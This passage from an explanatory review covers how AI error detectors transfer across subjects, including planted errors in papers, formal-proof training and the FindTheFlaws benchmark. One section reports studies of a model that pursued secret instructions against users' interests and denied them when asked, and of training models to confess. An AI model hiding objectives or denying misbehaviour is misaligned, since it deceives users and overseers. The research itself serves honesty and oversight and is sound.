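All five found more of the planted errors in the machine-learning papers, but a larger share of their flags there were false. The subject may not be the only cause of the difference in detection, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 planted the errors in one field and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the other.

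The last column gives the share of flags that were false, whereas the false-alarm rate defined earlier is the share of faultless papers that drew a flag. The two can move in opposite directions. On the clean machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 raised 131 flags with a one-sentence prompt, 12 of them false, and 69 with the detailed instructions, nine of them false. The share of false flags rose from 9% to 13%, but the number of false flags per paper fell from 0.8 to 0.6.

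Zubeldia and colleagues could not measure the usual false-alarm rate because a clean copy is free only of *planted* errors. Preprints contain real errors too, and this benchmark counts even a typo as an error, so probably few of the 30 papers were faultless. Treating every flag on a clean copy as a false alarm would penalise the most careful reviewer. The researchers therefore had GPT-4.1 pick out the clear objections in each review. Programs then checked objections about numbers and mathematics, and panels of language models judged those about citations and general issues. These checks classed each flag as real, false or ambiguous.

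The result then depends on the judges. The models on the panel for general issues agreed only moderately, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.58 between pairs. When models judged whether a review had caught a planted error, the correlations were at least 0.90. A person checked the judgements about planted errors for one paper and agreed with 127 of 132, but nobody checked the false flags in a similar way. Ambiguous flags don't count as false, although they still take up an author's time.

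The fields differed most in how often flags about mathematics were false. Across the systems built on leading models, the rate was 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% for flags about general issues. Authors therefore have reason to trust these systems' mathematical objections much less in a machine-learning paper than in an astrophysics one.

But the reviewers didn't necessarily raise more false alarms about mathematics in machine learning. Suppose they raised six in each field, along with 14 real or ambiguous objections in astrophysics and three in machine learning. False alarms would then make up 30% of the objections in astrophysics (6 of 20) and 67% in machine learning (6 of 9). The machine-learning papers had fewer displayed equations (a median of five, against 12), so they may have contained fewer real errors.

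The method of checking could also explain part of the difference. Skepthical's own mathematics module determined which mathematical flags counted as false, using computer algebra and comparing physical units. Machine-learning equations often have no units, so the module may be less reliable on them. Using the module may also favour Skepthical, because some of its mathematical objections came from the same module.

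Using a shorter prompt raised the share of false flags in astrophysics but made little difference in machine learning. The shorter prompt listed the four kinds of error without explaining how to look for them. In astrophysics, 17–27% of the flags from the three single models were false with this prompt, compared with 3–6% with the detailed one. In machine learning, the shares were 11–21% and 11–23%. A developer who compared the prompts only on machine-learning papers would have had no reason to expect more false flags from the shorter one in astrophysics.

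Citation errors show how much detection depends on knowledge of the field. With the detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found 18% of them in astrophysics and 58% in machine learning. Skepthical, which downloads and reads the cited papers, found 47% in astrophysics and 53% in machine learning. Zubeldia and colleagues conclude that the models have better knowledge of the machine-learning literature, and that more of the errors there could be caught from general knowledge. Giving a detector the relevant sources can partly make up for knowledge it lacks.

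The study provides little evidence about how well detection skill transfers after training. One of the reviewer models tested, OpenReviewer-8B, was trained on about 79,000 reviews of machine-learning papers, but it found only 1.7% of the planted errors in that field and 1.1% in astrophysics, so it had almost no skill to transfer.

### From formal proofs to ordinary reasoning

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, trained detectors on one kind of work and tested them on others. Their method, FoVer, has language models write solutions in a formal language so that a computer can check each step. Suppose a problem states that A implies B, that B implies C and that A is true. The checker accepts a step that concludes B from "A" and "A implies B". It rejects a later step that concludes C from "B" and "A implies B", because that step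 should have used "B implies C".

Kamoi and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to label each step "correct" or "incorrect", then tested them on ordinary text. The training set had 40,000 steps, half from logic problems and half from proofs about simple maths problems. Half of the steps were wrong, with natural errors and accurate labels.

In most of the tests, the detector chose one of seven solutions. It scored every step, gave each solution the score of its lowest-scoring step, and picked the solution with the highest score. The table shows how often the chosen answer was right in three areas unlike the training data.

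| Area | Llama: before → after training | Qwen: before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one statement follows from another | 47.8% → 55.6% | 58.4% → 58.4% |
| Puzzles about timetables, swapped objects and word order | 74.0% → 80.0% | 69.7% → 70.7% |
| Knowledge questions without maths | 56.8% → 54.8% | 58.0% → 60.4% |

Llama improved in the two areas that need careful inference but not on the knowledge questions, which fits the idea that models carry over checking habits, but not knowledge, to new subjects. Qwen, however, improved most on the knowledge questions. Changes of two points on 250 questions could be chance, so only Llama's gains are clear evidence of transfer.

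Training on more than one kind of work may help. On three of the unfamiliar tasks, Llama averaged 83.2% before training, 88.1% after training on logic alone, 89.2% after training on proofs alone and 91.5% after training on both. The combined set was twice as large, but Kamoi and colleagues found that a quarter of it worked about as well as the whole, so variety probably mattered more than size.

The main results don't include accuracy on faultless steps, and choosing the best of seven solutions tests only the order of the scores. On ProcessBench, the area under the ROC curve rose by about ten points for both models. This shows better sensitivity on ordinary maths, but not where the threshold lies.

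Kamoi and colleagues warn that training on formal labels may make detectors too strict. In one example, a solution rounds 245/45 = 5.444… to 5.44 while finding a whole number. The untrained model gave this step a score of 1.00 and the trained one gave it 0.68. The step would be wrong in a formal proof because the two numbers differ, but in an ordinary solution the rounding is harmless because the answer is 5 either way. The detector seems to have applied the standards of formal proof to an ordinary solution. Measuring how often this happens would require a large set of correct steps from ordinary solutions.

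### Models that admit their own mistakes

Training a model to report its own errors raises the same question of whether detection transfers to subjects it was not trained on. The model is then both author and detector, so a false alarm means it reports making an error it didn't make.

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 385 school-level questions from 12 subjects. Each question appeared twice, once with a correct answer and once with a false one, so half of the 770 examples had no error to admit. A follow-up then asked whether the answer was true. The researchers trained the model to give the false answers as well as honest replies to the follow-up. On new questions, it gave false answers 39% of the time and judged its answers correctly 96% of the time.

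They then tested a very different kind of misbehaviour. The model carried out long tasks for a user, such as booking travel, while following secret instructions to do something else, such as choosing one expensive airline. It was also told to keep this secret. When asked afterwards whether it had a secret objective, the original model always denied it. The trained model's F1 score was 0.98, with "has a secret objective" as the positive class. When it had no secret objective, it claimed to have one in 0–1% of its answers.

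This is impressive transfer from trivia questions, and the faultless half of the training data probably helped to keep false admissions low. Training a model without that half would show how much it helped. But the test was easy in one respect, because the secret objective was written in the model's instructions and the comparison sessions contained nothing secret. A harder test would include sessions with a confidential but harmless instruction, and check that the model didn't confess to working against the user.

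The wording of the question mattered too. When the researchers asked about harm instead of secret objectives, the F1 score was only 0.32 for one question and 0.55 for another. Some of the secret objectives were not obviously harmful, so a few of the denials may have been fair.

The training seems to transfer a readiness to report what the model already believes. Li and colleagues tested this with hard questions on which GPT-4.1 was consistently wrong. Training it to correctly call its answers false produced little transfer, while training it to call them true, as it believed, restored most of the effect. An error detector, by contrast, usually has to find errors that the author didn't notice.

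An unwanted side effect of training could also explain some of the result. After training, the model followed its developer's instructions over a conflicting user request 61% of the time, down from 72%. It may therefore have made some of its admissions because it was less likely to obey the order to keep the secret. Li and colleagues think this contributed but was not the main cause.

Joglekar and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models to write a separate confession after the main answer. *Split Personality Training* (2026) says the method rewards honesty independently of how well the model did the task, so admitting a failure should carry no penalty. It also says that confessions have a low rate of missed misbehaviour. That rate alone is not evidence that confessions are reliable, because a model that confessed after every answer would miss nothing. Judging their reliability also requires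 the rate of false confessions after honest work.

Further training could change either rate. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) reports that models' disclosure of their failures is unstable under reinforcement learning.

### FindTheFlaws as a test across subjects

Testing transfer properly requires both correct and flawed work from several subjects, labelled by people who know each subject. *FindTheFlaws*, the source of the clinician's results in the first section, provides this for medicine, mathematics, science, Python programs and Lojban, an invented language. It also includes labelled sentences on law and surgery. Recchia and colleagues suggest using it to test whether models trained on the steps of maths solutions can find errors in fields such as medicine and law. Their experiments tested only general-purpose models.

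The published scores are hard to compare across subjects because they are F1 scores with "correct" as the positive class. A judge that approves everything therefore scores higher on subjects where more of the work is faultless. The scores don't give the false-alarm rate, but they do set an upper limit on it. A judge with a score of s that misses no errors has a false-alarm rate of 2(1 − s)/(2 − s), and a judge with the same score that misses some errors has a lower rate. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the others.

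| Material | Faultless / faulty | Best model's score | Score for approving everything | Highest possible false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | 62 / 160 | 0.937 | 0.44 | 12% |
| Science solutions | 191 / 191 | 0.799 | 0.67 | 33% |
| Solutions that apply theorems | 95 / 95 | 0.872 | 0.67 | 23% |
| Python programs | 316 / 317 | 0.981 | 0.67 | 4% |
| Sentences on law | 200 / 196 | 0.901 | 0.67 | 18% |
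| Sentences on Lojban | 399 / 648 | 0.903 | 0.55 | 18% |
| Sentences on surgery | 1,245 / 568 | 0.936 | 0.81 | 12% |

The best scores on medical answers and on surgery are almost the same, but the surgery score is much less impressive because approving everything there would score 0.81. On science, the best model's false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 0% to 33%. The individual verdicts would be a better basis for studying false alarms with this set.

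The subjects seem to need different knowledge. Only o3 matched the human expert on Lojban, while nearly all the models beat the single clinician on medical answers. The models' ranking also changed between subjects. Recchia and colleagues found that o3-mini explained errors in science solutions well but did very poorly on law, where the Claude models were strong.

However, the source of the errors differs between subjects. All the medical errors are natural mistakes by models, whereas experts wrote the flawed science solutions. A detector that did better on one subject than the other might be responding to the kind of error rather than to the subject.

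### Leaving one subject out

A test of transfer should change the subject and keep everything else as constant as possible. One way to do this is to leave each subject out of training in turn:

1. Choose at least five subjects that differ in both knowledge and conventions. Physics would be a poor choice to leave out if mathematics stayed in.
2. Have the same few generators attempt problems in every subject, and keep problems that they solve about half the time. This roughly matches difficulty.
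3. Use the generators' natural errors. Ask specialists to label the work, and to include faultless work that looks wrong to outsiders.
4. For each subject, train a detector on all the others. Train another on all the subjects, with the same total number of examples and the same mix of faulty and faultless work.
5. Test both detectors and the untrained model on new work in the subject left out. Report the detection rate and the false-alarm rate at the original threshold, then again after refitting it on separate faultless work.

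Here is how the results might look if medicine were left out. The rates are invented, and d′ and c are calculated from them.

| Detector | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 60% | 15% | 1.29 | 0.39 |
| Trained on the other subjects | 77% | 30% | 1.26 | −0.11 |
| Trained on all subjects | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |

Training on the other subjects raised detection in medicine almost as much as training on medicine itself, but d′ did not rise. The detector became more likely to report an error whether or not there was one, so refitting the threshold would remove the extra detections along with the false alarms.

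Planting errors would take less work, but it makes the subjects hard to compare. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) describes a test with mostly balanced sets of good and bad work in four areas. Every verdict is a single word, "approve" or "reject", but the kind of error varies. The bad maths solutions contain one altered calculation, the bad programs contain one altered operation, and the bad answers to factual questions are popular misconceptions. A difference in results between areas could therefore come from the kind of error rather than the subject.

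Matching subjects by how often generators succeed is also imperfect, because errors may still be easier to see in one subject than in another. Comparing detectors on the same work within one subject avoids this problem.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false-alarm rate from 5% in one subject to 15% in another, a researcher needs about 140 independent pieces of faultless work in each. *FindTheFlaws* has enough for science and Python, but only 62 for medicine and 95 for theorems. Its sets of sentences are larger, but many of the sentences come from the same solution, so they provide less information than the same number of independent sentences would.

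Averages over subjects can hide important failures in individual subjects, as SCRIT's average on science did. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 2% in four subjects and 42% in a fifth has an average rate of 10%, which doesn't match its rate in any subject. Reports should therefore give the results for each subject separately, with the number of faultless pieces used to calculate each rate.
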